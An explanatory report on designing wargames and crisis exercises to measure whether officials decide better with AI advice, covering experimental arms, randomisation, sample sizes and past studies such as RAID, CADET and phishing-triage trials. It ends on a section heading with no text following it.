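# Timed wargames and crisis exercises as tests of how well officials decide with AI advice

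## What these exercises are and what they try to measure

A crisis exercise is a simulated emergency in which people decide and act. Armed forces, ministries and emergency services hold them because real wars and disasters are rare and mistakes in them kill people. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) traces the military form to Prussia in the 1820s, when an officer named von Reisswitz and his son wrote rules for manoeuvring troops in a game they called Kriegsspiel. Some recent exercises add an AI tool that recommends what to do, and some of their designers want to find out whether people decide better with it.

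### An invented flood, from start to finish

Six players, the people whose decisions the exercise studies, sit in a county's emergency operations centre, where officials direct the response to a disaster. They have 40 minutes on the clock. The river is rising, and they have bus seats for 5,000 people before nightfall. The districts near the water are Riverside (3,000 residents), Millfield (2,000) and Old Town (2,500). One screen shows an AI adviser, a tool that offers information, options or a recommendation but leaves the decision to the players. Five minutes in, it recommends evacuating Riverside and Millfield, which would fill every seat.

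The control team, which military organisers often call the white cell, sits next door. Its members keep the clock, play everybody outside the room from the mayor to the bus company, and release pieces of news, called injects, at times they have chosen in advance. The players must not see the schedule, or they would wait for the next inject. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) tells organisers to keep its *Controller and Evaluator (C/E) Handbook*, a template for tabletop exercises, away from players because it contains the scenario.

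At minute 15 an engineer phones to say that water is seeping through the levee at Old Town. The AI adviser uses river gauge data and doesn't receive the call, so its recommendation doesn't change. Replacing Millfield with Old Town in the evacuation plan would take 5,500 seats, 500 more than the county has. At minute 28 the mayor demands a public statement, and one player leaves the discussion to write it. When time runs out, the players order the evacuation of Riverside and Millfield.

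The control team now decides what that order leads to, a step called adjudication. Suppose its flood model gives the leaking levee a one-in-three chance of failing overnight. A controller rolls a die, with a one or a two meaning failure, and gets a four, so Old Town stays dry. Besides dice and models, NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* lists expert rulings, agreement among the players and fixed rules as methods of adjudication. The second turn opens with the buses in Millfield, a traffic jam outside Riverside and another 40 minutes on the clock.

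Afterwards everyone takes part in the after-action review, a structured discussion of what the players meant to happen, what did happen and why. According to the log, the player who took the engineer's call didn't pass it on until minute 31. Nobody had asked whether the AI adviser's recommendation took the levee into account. The players are content because nobody drowned, but that depended on a die roll. If the die had shown a two, the same order would have left 2,500 people behind a broken levee.

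To learn something about the AI adviser, a designer therefore has to measure decision quality rather than just count drownings. Decision quality means how good the choice was given what the players could have known at minute 40. The designer also has to compare players who have the adviser with similar players who don't. Designers may also want to know whether players followed the adviser when it was right and overruled it when it was wrong, since people can trust a machine too much (automation bias) or too little (algorithm aversion). Designers can't answer either question from a single run of the flood, because no other team faced the same river without the adviser and nobody agreed beforehand what a good order would look like.

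### Wargames, tabletops and experiments

The flood exercise is a wargame even though it doesn't involve a war. NATO Allied Command Transformation requires that people in a wargame make decisions, meet friction (an opponent, too few seats, a late phone call), and respond to the consequences. *Wargaming for International Relations research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) gives nearly the same definition, with human players, an immersive scenario, rules, and outcomes that depend on what the players do.

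If the officials' decisions had no consequences, the flood game would be a discussion-based tabletop exercise. A facilitator would describe the situation and ask the same six officials what each would do. They might discover that two agencies had booked the same buses, but the next item would be the same whatever they answered. A tabletop is cheap to run, easy to pause and good for finding holes in a plan, but the players don't face the results of a bad choice. Organisers do not always use "game" and "tabletop" to mark this difference. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency's doctrine, *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), classes both as discussion-based exercises. An event's name is therefore a poor guide to its format, and it is more useful to check whether the players' decisions changed what happened next.

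In a laboratory experiment, a researcher might seat 200 volunteers at separate screens, show them all the same map and randomly choose half to see the AI's recommendation. Any sizeable difference between the halves is then very probably due to the recommendation, because nothing else differs systematically. However, the volunteers have no colleagues, no mayor and probably no experience of floods. A survey experiment leaves out even more of the real setting. Each respondent reads a page about the flood, with or without the AI's advice, and picks an answer. Thousands can take part, but they do not interact or see any result, and the researcher cannot be sure that they took in the one sentence that differed.

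Some researchers have tried to build something in between. In *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL*, Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues (2022) describe a game about nuclear escalation among three fictional countries, Orange, Green and Purple. Thousands of people have played it in hundreds of games, and the designers vary which weapons the players hold while keeping everything else fixed. The researchers acknowledge that SIGNAL lacks the immersion of a tactical wargame and the contact with professional policymakers that a seminar-style game offers. *Evidence of the unthinkable*, an article on the same weapons question, compared results from such a wargame with those of a survey experiment. The analysis suggested that nuclear use was more likely when players had the tailored weapons, and the effect was statistically significant in the survey.

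Experts disagree about how much wargames can measure. NATO Allied Command Transformation holds that no two wargames are alike, that a wargame alone is seldom suited to producing numbers, and that it should not be used alone to predict anything. Goldblum and Reddie (2023), in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, accept this as a description of most existing games but blame the way they are designed. They propose running a game many times, with and without the thing under study, and assigning players at random. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues stress that wargames come closer to real behaviour than surveys do. Tecott (2022), reviewing their article in *Article Review 157*, replies that wargames can be more realistic than surveys and still not be realistic enough. On the question of AI advice, Goldblum and Reddie have the stronger argument, because showing that officials decide better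 with the advice than without it requires a comparison, even though designing a game to allow one makes it less realistic.

### Where the AI sits

This report covers exercises in which AI advises the players, as it does in the flood exercise. News reports about "AI in wargames" often concern other uses of AI.

AI can help the control team. At the US Army War College, instructors used large language models to adjudicate a three-day student game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Spahr, Mandle and Stinchfield described it in the college's online journal, War Room, in September 2025. The instructors gave the model both teams' plans and used it to find where they collided and recommend an outcome. For large battles, the instructors decided the result themselves and had the model estimate the losses. They also had to correct details the model invented. The students used a language model to help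 draft their plans. Using AI both to draft and to judge plans is harmless in a classroom, but it would spoil a test of AI advice, because the judging model may rate the sort of plan that a similar model writes more highly.

AI can also play the opponent, as it did in a Marine Corps tournament and in an exercise for members of the US Congress in July 2026. Such games can show how people fare against a machine, but the people may have no AI help themselves.

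Finally, AI can replace the players. The best-known early case is a simulation that George Mason University's National Security Institute and Mercatus Center held in December 2023 using OpenAI's GPT-4, since superseded (Jaffer and Jones, 2024, *Artificial Instinct*). It was set in the Taiwan Strait in 2026, with an American destroyer adrift and Chinese vessels around it. Nine people played a committee of deputy cabinet-level officials. GPT-4 played a second committee, speaking for all nine posts and for the group as a whole. Both committees received the same background and the same injects over three turns of about 40 minutes each, with roughly ten for questionnaires and thirty for deliberation. Institute staff played China and responded to each committee separately.

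The human committee threatened force, announced that the navy would escort merchant ships through the strait, and prepared massive sanctions. GPT-4 relied mainly on diplomacy and defensive measures and never proposed escorts. China backed down when it faced the humans, but when it faced GPT-4, it seized Kinmen and Matsu, two small island groups that Taiwan holds close to the Chinese coast.

This result is weak evidence that human judgement was better. Each committee played only once. Americans decided how China would react, and Jaffer and Jones acknowledge that these people were not fully separate from the human committee's discussions and that the event lacked a robust control. The human committee had ruled out using force to defend the two islands, so its success depended on how a handful of colleagues read its signals, and different colleagues might have called its bluff.

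No one in the simulation received advice from an AI. GPT-4 had listed measures that the human players never considered, including plans for evacuation and humanitarian aid and a campaign against Chinese propaganda. In the debriefing, the players said they would probably have considered such options, and often adopted them, if staff or an AI "copilot" had suggested them. Their answers are a reason to test AI advice in an experiment, but they cannot replace one. People are bad at judging what they would have done, and considering more options would also have taken up some of the thirty minutes available for deliberation.

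### Training, assessing people, research

An exercise may be useless as evidence if its organisers built it for another purpose, even if it puts an AI adviser in the right role. The UK Ministry of Defence cites 1966 advice from Francis McHugh of the US Naval War College that a wargame's primary objective should be either to give commanders experience in making decisions (training) or to produce information about decisions (research). A third purpose is assessment, where the organiser wants to know whether a particular officer is good enough.

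Good training adapts to the trainee. Instructors at the Army War College adjusted outcomes so that students had to deal with certain situations, such as recovering a disabled ship. That makes sense for teaching, but two teams no longer face the same problem, so a researcher cannot compare them. Tecott observes that adjudicators sometimes steer a game where they want it to go without admitting it.

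People may behave differently in a wargame when they expect to be assessed. NATO Allied Command Transformation warns that some players refuse to decide anything for fear of judgement, and it separates wargames from events that grade participants on how well they follow plans and procedures. An AI adviser could make this worse, because an officer who expects to be graded on the final order may follow the AI's advice just to have something else to blame. Even so, a retired Army major commenting under the *War Room* article wanted performance in such games to weigh heavily in promotions.

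An exercise built for research would in turn serve trainers and assessors poorly. Suppose the flood designers run it with twenty teams and withhold the AI adviser from ten. They plant a mistake in its advice (a seeded error) and leave it uncorrected until play ends. The scenario has to stay simple and identical for everyone, even if a team becomes bored or lost. Trainees would learn less than if an instructor stepped in. It would also be an unfair test of individuals, because a player's result would depend partly on which group they were randomly assigned to.

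A looser kind of research, which Goldblum and Reddie call exploration, brings experts together to play a game once and see which questions come up. They complain that people often confuse it with analysis, and that designers and participants tend to believe a game's results hold more generally. The George Mason simulation was useful as exploration.

### Officials at the table

Serving politicians do take part in these events. In April 2023, members of the House select committee on China played out a Chinese attack on Taiwan with maps and markers, according to an Associated Press report in The Independent. On 21 July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran another Taiwan crisis exercise, set in the summer of 2027, for members of that committee and the House Committee on Homeland Security. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled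 cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* names Michael McCaul, a former chairman of the homeland security committee, among the participants. The members had to decide which transport networks to defend first and whether moving American forces would deter or provoke China. The organisers sent reporters out before play so that members could speak candidly.

CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise in which an AI agent played the opponent, Beijing. Its makers trained it on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented cyber operations. Over three moves, each side spread tokens across ten targets, such as ports, freight rail and logistics software. A side won a target by placing three more tokens on it than the other side.

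That rule is a form of adjudication, and its results are weak evidence of how well the lawmakers decided. Suppose each side had 20 tokens and the defender protected every target equally, with two tokens on each. An attacker who has seen this can put five on each of four targets and win all four by three tokens. The attacker loses nothing elsewhere, because the defender leads there by only two. In the first move, Red Kraken likewise responded to defences that the American team had already set out. Spreading resources cautiously may be sensible for a government that cannot know where an attack will come, but it would still score poorly under the token count.

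CSIS reports no score for the quality of the members' decisions and no second group that played under other conditions. It also does not mention an AI adviser on the American side. It concludes that the game demonstrated how effectively a trained agent can mimic Beijing, and notes that the attacks on ports resembled Volt Typhoon, a real Chinese hacking campaign. The resemblance is weak evidence because CSIS had trained the agent on records of past Chinese operations. The event's purpose was to give lawmakers a feel for the trade-offs. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026), they played US officials and policy advisers, which is not the job a member of Congress would do in a real crisis over Taiwan.

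## Comparing decisions made with and without AI

Suppose a team in the flood exercise uses the AI adviser, and scorers give its evacuation order 68 points out of 100. The same six people might have scored 50 or 75 without the adviser. To tell whether the adviser helped, the designer also needs scores from similar teams that worked under other conditions. Each condition is an arm of the experiment, and the choice of arms determines which questions the designer can answer.

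### Choosing the arms

Suppose the designer runs four arms. Teams without AI average 60 points, and teams with the AI adviser average 68. The adviser's recommendations, carried out with no human involvement, average 72. Teams with two extra human planners instead of the AI average 70.

Most sponsors want to know whether the adviser helps, and comparing the first two arms shows that it raised scores by 8 points. The AI-alone arm shows that teams lost 4 points on average by departing from the AI's recommendations. That wouldn't justify removing the officials, because in the next flood they may get a phone call about a levee that the software never receives. The arm with extra planners shows that, in this exercise, a county could have got the same benefit by hiring people, so the choice depends on what planners and software cost.

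Many studies don't compare people deciding with AI advice to people deciding without it, which is the comparison a buyer of an AI adviser would need. *Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management* (2025) compared an agent trained by trial and error with disaster victims, volunteers and managers, who chose alone in a web application. The design can show whether the agent or the humans chose better, but nobody chose with the agent's help. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) compared West Point cadets with the general public on a military target identification task, with help from either an algorithm or a human analyst. Comparing the two sources of help shows whether people treat a machine's advice differently from a colleague's, but not whether they need advice at all.

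### Assigning teams and scenarios

If teams could choose whether to use AI, the confident and technically minded ones might choose it, and the AI group would then score higher even if the AI didn't help. Assigning teams at random prevents this. Any differences between the groups at the start are then due to chance, which statistical tests account for.

With few teams, random assignment can still leave one arm with more experience than the other. Suppose eight of 20 teams include somebody who has managed a real flood. If the designer splits the teams at random into two arms of ten, there is a 17% chance that one arm gets at least six of those eight. A simple remedy is to pair teams with similar experience first, then toss a coin to decide which team in each pair joins which arm.

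In a crossover design, every team plays once with the AI and once without it, so differences in ability between teams largely cancel out. But teams also improve with practice. If AI advice raises a team's score by 5 points and practice from a first game raises it by 8, then having every team play without AI first would make the AI scores 13 points higher, and 8 of those points would come from practice. The US Air Force used this order in one of its DASH experiments, where a staff fought one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it, according to Breaking Defense.

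The usual fix is to have half the teams start with the AI and half start without it. The teams that start with the AI score 3 points lower with it than without it, the others score 13 points higher, and the average is 5, which is the AI's true effect. But this works only if practice helps equally in both orders. A team that learns to ask about levees while using the AI may keep doing so in the later game without it. If that habit adds 4 points to the later score, the average falls to 3 and understates the AI's benefit.

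The second game also needs a new scenario, or players will remember the engineer's call from the first. Teams might score 10 points lower on a wildfire than on the flood, which would hide the adviser's effect if every team had AI for the wildfire. Designers can test both scenarios on people outside the study to compare their difficulty, then rotate them so that each appears equally often with and without AI, and equally often first and second.

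### Keeping opponents and scorers ignorant

A member of the control team who plays the mayor may phone more often if she thinks the team with AI is having an easy time. An opposing commander may take more or fewer risks against a team with AI. Designers therefore try not to tell these people whether the team they face has AI. Afterwards, designers can check whether this worked by asking them to guess. If half the teams had AI, guesses that are right about half the time suggest that the guessers couldn't tell.

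Scorers also should not know which plans were made with AI advice, since an officer who dislikes computers may mark down a plan that looks computer-made. Players will usually know which group they are in, because they can see whether they have an AI adviser. A designer can at least train both groups equally and avoid telling either which is expected to do better.

### RAID: predictive software against a four-person staff

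The most thorough early attempt to do all this was Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making (RAID), a programme that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran from 2004 to 2008. Its software used game-theoretic search and a model of the enemy's emotions to predict where insurgents would move in a city battle and to recommend countermoves. *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes the programme's first two experiments, both held in 2005.

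A friendly (Blue) commander led 18 four-soldier teams and five armoured vehicles against 20 three-fighter enemy (Red) teams. Five experienced wargamers played Red, using any tactics they liked. An Army combat simulator determined who saw whom, who fired and who died. The missions included defending buildings, attacking a target and withdrawing to a rally point. Each game lasted about two hours. In some games the commander had RAID, and in the others he had a staff of two operations experts and two intelligence experts, who supplied the same kinds of prediction. The organisers paused the battle every 15 minutes to give him an update.

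The games came in pairs with the same commander, mission and starting positions. The two games were several days apart, and their order varied. Nobody told the Red players whether they faced the software or the staff, and in exit interviews they could not tell. The organisers threw out a few pairs as contaminated. That is reasonable if they decided before seeing the scores, but Ownby and Kott do not say whether they did.

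Each game gave the Blue side a weighted score that rose with progress towards the objective and enemy deaths, and fell with friendly losses and harm to bystanders. Across the two experiments, the commander scored higher with RAID in 11 of 18 pairs. A fair coin gives 11 or more heads in 18 tosses about 24% of the time, so this is weak evidence of an advantage. In the nine pairs of the second experiment, RAID games averaged 75.5 points and staff games 72.3, with a standard deviation (the typical spread of scores) of 10.

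Ownby and Kott report a statistical significance of 81% for that difference, below the usual standard of 95%. Their figure is close to what a one-sided test gives if the 10 points describe the spread of the nine differences. In that case, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 4.5 points in the staff's favour to 11 points in RAID's. The average met the programme's stated goal, which was only that a RAID-assisted commander should score as high as one with a larger staff, but RAID could still have been somewhat worse.

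The software did better on narrower tasks. The staff's predictions of enemy positions were on average twice as far off as RAID's. RAID also spotted demoralised enemy teams 10 to 15 minutes sooner. Red attempted nine feints. RAID detected four and the staff three, a difference that Ownby and Kott rightly call insignificant. An adviser can evidently predict much better than a human staff without improving the commander's results nearly as much.

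The experiment's design limits what it can show about advice in two ways. Commanders had to follow RAID's general recommendations and could deviate only as needed to carry them out, so the experiment tested the software's plans more than a commander's judgement about when to accept them. It also had no arm in which the commander worked alone, even though Ownby and Kott point out that a commander at this level wouldn't normally have a dedicated staff in battle. The four experts set a demanding standard, but a unit deciding whether to buy RAID would have wanted to know how much it helped a commander who had no staff.

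The first two experiments also gave both sides complete and accurate knowledge of where everyone was. In later ones, Blue started with information on only about a fifth of the enemy. *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems* (Kott and Milks, 2016) reports that each experiment in the series comprised 20 to 30 games over about two weeks. Every game now had a different starting situation, and the organisers used expert assessments to divide the games at random into two roughly comparable groups, one for RAID and one for the human staff. This removed the risk that a commander would remember the first game of a pair, but it made the comparison depend on the experts' judgement of which battles were equally hard.

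Kott and Milks also explain why they wanted to compare RAID with a human staff. If Red hides well, any method of locating it will do badly, so the raw error depends as much on Red as on the software. Their criterion was whether RAID's error was probably smaller than the staff's when both had the same information. Suppose clever hiding adds 50 metres to both errors. RAID's raw error then looks much worse, but the gap between its error and the staff's stays the same.

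To measure the error, Kott and Milks drew a circle around each estimated enemy position and enlarged the circles until they contained half of the true positions. In 60% of estimates, the radius was at most 76 metres for RAID and 115 metres for the staff. Kott and Milks acknowledge that this measure ignores the less accurate half of the positions in each estimate. The recording may also have favoured RAID, because the computer logged its estimates every minute, whereas the staff entered new ones about every 15 minutes and may have been judged on outdated positions.

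### CADET: two teams and a blind test

The Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool (CADET) helped commanders plan before a battle by expanding a sketched course of action into a timetable of up to 500 tasks for the different units. In a trial at Fort Leavenworth with Army officers who had 11 to 23 years of service, one team of eight planned by hand and another team of eight used a set of decision aids that included CADET. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) reports that the two teams' plans were of comparable quality and that the computer-aided team finished much faster. The original report, *AI on the Battlefield* (Rasch, Kott and Forbus, 2002), concluded that the experiment had "dispelled concerns" about harm to the creative side of command.

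Sixteen officers took part, but there was only one team in each arm, so any effect of the tools is mixed up with every other difference between the two teams. Suppose planning teams' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. Two teams picked at random and given identical tools would differ by more than 9 points about half the time. Tools that lowered a team's score by 10 points could therefore look harmless if the stronger team happened to get them. With one team per arm, the researchers also couldn't estimate how much teams vary. The time saving is more believable, provided it was too large to be explained by ordinary differences between teams.

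Kott and colleagues ran a separate test with much better scoring. They took five brigade-sized attack scenarios from past Army exercises and the handwritten plans human staffs had produced for them. They made a CADET plan for each scenario, and a retired officer changed 2 or 3% of the entries. To present every plan in two styles, the researchers tidied copies of the human plans to look machine-made and added spelling mistakes and inconsistent abbreviations to copies of the CADET plans. Nine judges, most of them serving colonels and lieutenant colonels, each graded four of the 20 resulting packages and never saw the same scenario twice.

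CADET's plans averaged 4.2 on a ten-point scale and the human plans 4.4, with a standard deviation of about 2. *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (2016) reports that CADET won two of the scenarios, lost two and drew one. The judges showed no bias against plans that looked computer-made, though some disliked how detailed CADET's plans were.

Kott and colleagues conclude that CADET works faster "without loss of quality", but they had too few gradings to establish that quality was equal. Nine judges each graded four packages, which gives 36 gradings, or 18 per side. Even if all 36 were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 1.4 points either way. CADET's plans could have been more than 1.5 points worse, a large difference when the average plan scores about 4. The evidence on speed is stronger. A CADET plan took about 0.4 hours of an officer's time, against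 an estimated 16 for a human staff. The 16 hours come from the recollections of people who knew similar exercises, and the 0.4 excludes the time spent entering the sketch into the computer, but the gap is fortyfold, so these errors are unlikely to reverse the result.

### How many teams an exercise needs

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which they call 80% power, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. For two equal arms, the number of units needed in each is roughly

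n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where d is the true difference divided by the standard deviation. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a difference of half a standard deviation, the formula gives 63 units per arm, and a small correction for having to estimate the spread makes it 64. If the unit is a team of five, the exercise needs 128 teams, or 640 people.

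| Teams per arm | People in total (teams of five) | Difference detectable with 80% power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 100 | 1.3 standard deviations |
| 20 | 200 | 0.9 |
| 64 | 640 | 0.5 |
| 175 | 1,750 | 0.3 |

An effect of 1.3 standard deviations is very large, since the average team with AI would outscore 90% of the teams without it. In the imaginary flood results, the adviser raised scores by 8 points. If the standard deviation among teams is 10 points, that is an effect of 0.8 standard deviations, and the designer would need about 26 teams per arm to have a good chance of detecting it.

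Few exercises have anywhere near enough teams to compare decisions made with and without AI reliably. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (2026) analysed 23 teams with a total of 76 learners, and describes that sample as comparable to or larger than those in earlier studies of collaborative cybersecurity work. The study had no AI arm, but if half the teams had used an AI adviser, it could have reliably detected only an effect of about 1.2 standard deviations or more. When a small exercise finds no difference, the most likely explanation is often that it was too small. *Telemedicine in Disaster Medicine* found that remote paramedics guided staff through a simulated disaster about as well as remote physicians did, but it sensibly calls its findings preliminary and recommends adequately powered studies.

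It is tempting to count players instead of teams, since 20 teams of five contain 100 people. But teammates hear the same phone call, argue with one another and defer to the same loud colleague. If she misreads the map, all five may give the same wrong answer, and the researcher has learned about one mistake rather than five. Statisticians measure this overlap with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that lies between teams. The number of players has to be divided by

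1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the team size and ρ the intraclass correlation. If ρ is 0.5, the divisor for teams of five is 3, and 100 players carry about as much information as 33 independent people. If the team issues a single order, ρ is in effect 1 and there are just 20 observations.

Ignoring this produces more false positives. With ρ at 0.5, a researcher who treats all 100 players as independent will find a "significant" effect of a useless adviser about 26% of the time instead of 5%. If the researcher gives all five players on a team the team's score, the figure is 38%. *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students* avoided this mistake by randomising existing teams, 41 students in all, and analysing the results by team. The teams without a language model gained more confidence in managing trauma, although confidence is a poor substitute for a measure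 of what they decided.

A crossover, in which each team plays once with AI and once without, needs fewer teams. If a team's two scores correlate at 0.6, about 27 teams playing twice can detect the half-standard-deviation effect that would otherwise take 128 teams playing once. Even with paired games, RAID's designers would have needed nearly 80 pairs to have an 80% chance of confirming an advantage of 3.2 points, and they had only nine in that experiment. Those pairs were also not fully independent, because they shared a small pool of commanders and the same Red cell.

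### A large wargame about an AI weapon

The Stanford-led wargame in *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) came closer to a useful number of teams, with 48. Its 214 players had military, government, intelligence or academic backgrounds. Each team advised the US president in a confrontation near Taiwan, set in 2026, in which Chinese militia boats surrounded an American carrier group.

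The researchers randomised by team. In the first move, each team read that a new AI-enabled weapon had either high or low accuracy and that its crew had either much or little training. In the second move, the weapon had misfired and killed Chinese militia members, and China wanted either to escalate or to preserve the status quo. Varying several things at once lets all 48 teams contribute to each comparison. If the split was even, 24 teams had the accurate weapon and 24 the inaccurate one, and the same teams could be divided again by crew training or by China's posture.

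China's posture changed what the teams did, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect. With only 24 teams in each group, the researchers were likely to detect only a large effect. If half the teams with the inaccurate weapon chose some action, roughly 86% of the other teams would have needed to choose it for the researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

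Every team got the same second move whatever it had recommended in the first. The president used the weapon even if the players had advised against it. This kept the teams comparable, but it removed the consequences of players' decisions, which normally distinguish a wargame from a tabletop discussion.

The experiment did not directly test AI advice, because the AI in the scenario was a weapon described on paper and no team had a tool that recommended what to do. The researchers also had three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, simulate whole teams in the same scenario, with 80 games for each set-up. For 9 to 16 of the 21 possible actions, depending on the model, the simulated teams chose the action about as often as the human teams did. These simulations are an AI-alone arm, using models that are now old. They measured how closely the models resembled people, but could not show who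 decided better because the designers had built the scenario to have no best action.

### Civil crisis managers

Emergency managers are already buying AI tools, but *AI and the Future of Emergency Management*, a RAND study (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026), notes that they have limited standardised information about how the products perform in their work. A search for controlled exercises from 2025 and 2026 found none in which teams of emergency managers worked with and without a language-model adviser. For ambulance services, the review *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* lists just five studies of AI support for dispatch and operational decisions, and only one was a randomised trial.

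The best controlled trial the search found involved cybersecurity staff working alone. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to three groups. Each analyst sorted 25 reported emails into malicious and harmless, with pay that depended on speed and accuracy. The control group got the emails in random order. The "Aware" group saw the AI agent's verdict on each email and the reasons for it, with the emails it had classified as malicious at the top. The "Blind" group got the emails in the same order as the "Aware" group but didn't know an AI had arranged them.

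The Blind arm separates the benefit of a well-sorted queue from the benefit of advice. Bono estimates that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. About 83% of that gain came from the agent's sorting, which spares analysts the emails it classifies as harmless, and 17% from its verdicts and explanations. An exercise with only two arms could not have shown that most of the gain came from sorting rather than advice.

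The 6.5 figure is also partly calculated, on the assumptions that analysts never look at emails the agent has cleared and that the agent makes no mistakes. The analysts in the experiment went through all 25 emails, though the agent did make no mistakes on the original set. The figure falls to 3.1 if the queue contains more malicious emails and the agent catches 80% of them and is right about 80% of the emails it flags as malicious.

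Since the agent had made no mistakes, Bono planted one in each analyst's queue, a malicious email that the agent appeared to have cleared. Analysts who saw the false clearance missed the email 46% of the time, against 17% in the control group. When the agent correctly cleared a harmless email, analysts agreed 86% of the time, while the control group got such emails right 65% of the time. In a queue with 19 correctly cleared emails and one planted mistake, analysts with the agent would sort about four more harmless emails correctly but miss 0.3 more malicious ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a missed attack does. Bono correctly stresses in the summary that analysts did not automatically accept the agent's judgement that an email was malicious, but they were much more willing to accept its judgement that one was harmless.

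Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent, so an independent replication would be valuable. The task was also very unlike a crisis, because nobody had to persuade a colleague and one email did not affect the next.

Christopher Whyte of Virginia Commonwealth University's Wilder School has run experiments that look more like crises. In Whyte (2025), *Artificial Intelligence and the “Great Machine” Problem*, security professionals responded to a simulated crisis. The school says that almost 700 emergency management and homeland security professionals from four countries took part and that the threat was foreign interference in an election. Some faced only human hackers, while others faced a crisis with varying degrees of AI involvement. Participants became warier and less assertive when they saw AI shaping key events. That effect disappeared among those who thought AI could fully replace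 their work.

*Bolts from the blue*, another of Whyte's studies, compared conditions closer to those needed to test AI advice. According to the VCU Wilder School, military and policy professionals played with no AI, with AI as a decision aid, or with AI that had authority to decide. They hesitated and asked for more intelligence when the AI was in charge, but behaved much as usual when it was only an aid. Hesitation may be wise or disastrous depending on the crisis, so this change in behaviour doesn't establish whether they decided better.

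Large randomised comparisons of language-model advice are feasible in ordinary professional work. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics, where researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a language model and followed 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI arm and 2.0% in the other, a difference that was not significant after statistical adjustment. The researchers could collect thousands of outcomes because patients arrive every day. Crisis decisions are harder to compare this way because a county emergency team may wait years for its next flood, and an exercise that occupies six officials for an afternoon yields one order to score.

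## The AI adviser: what it says, when, and how often it is wrong

The result of an exercise with an AI arm means little unless the reader knows what the advice contained, when the players saw it and how often it was wrong. The amount of advice also varies widely. In DASH 2, one of the US Air Force's experiments with AI planning tools, two vendors' software each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to AFCEA, a US association for military communications. That is about 300 solutions per problem. A planner who has to sort through them gets a very different kind of help than the flood team, which sees a single recommendation.

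How the adviser presents its advice also matters. "Black Box Warfare", whose abstract is reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), tested a close replica of a real targeting adviser on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, especially when a strike risked high collateral damage. The aversion weakened when the replica showed explanations, so results from a tool that explains its advice may not apply to a buyer's tool that doesn't.

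### Live models and scripted advice

The most realistic adviser is a live model that generates advice during play and answers whatever the players ask. *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) describes one built for a simulation in which players protect a secure site from intruders and other threats. OpenAI's o1 took about two minutes to write an overall plan at the start. The faster o1-mini produced a new suggestion within about ten seconds when the situation changed, and GPT-4o answered questions. Ten employees of the simulation company CAE, none with military experience, each played with and without the adviser, at a slow and a fast tempo. The suggestions were credible, but the players did not handle threats measurably faster or better with them. They made little use of the adviser and found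 it distracting, especially when they were busy. With ten players, the study could reliably detect only a large benefit.

Live models also give different players different advice. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 US physicians diagnosed written cases with a customised GPT-4, which could suggest different diagnoses to physicians who had entered the same case. Suppose the flood adviser tells seven of ten teams to evacuate Riverside and Millfield, and tells the other three to evacuate Old Town as well. If those three do better, the advice may have helped them, or they may be better teams who asked better questions. The average over all ten still measures the tool's effect on teams like these, which is what a buyer wants to know, but it doesn't show how people respond to a particular piece of advice.

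With scripted advice, designers write every recommendation before play, and each team reads the same words at minute 5. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a mammography experiment of this kind, in which 27 radiologists saw simulated suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. In a wargame, players who ask whether a scripted recommendation takes the levee into account can't get an answer. The script also becomes outdated as the players' decisions change the situation. If a team sends its buses to Old Town at minute 10, a recommendation written for minute 20 may assume that the buses are still in the depot.

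A hidden human who plays the AI can deal with both problems. Researchers call this a Wizard of Oz experiment. The "wizard" can answer the levee question, ideally by choosing from prepared replies so that all teams get similar answers. But a person types slowly, gets tired and may unwittingly help a struggling team. *On LLM Wizards* (2024) examines how language models behave in the wizard's role. A model types faster, but its answers again vary between players.

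Researchers who write the advice themselves may also invent unrealistic mistakes. For this reason, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues used a working image detector in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with the detector's estimate. The detector was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. Every expert saw the same estimate for a given image. The designer of a flood exercise could similarly run a language model on the scenario beforehand and show every team the recorded answer, but only until the teams' decisions diverge.

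### Freezing the model, keeping logs and training players

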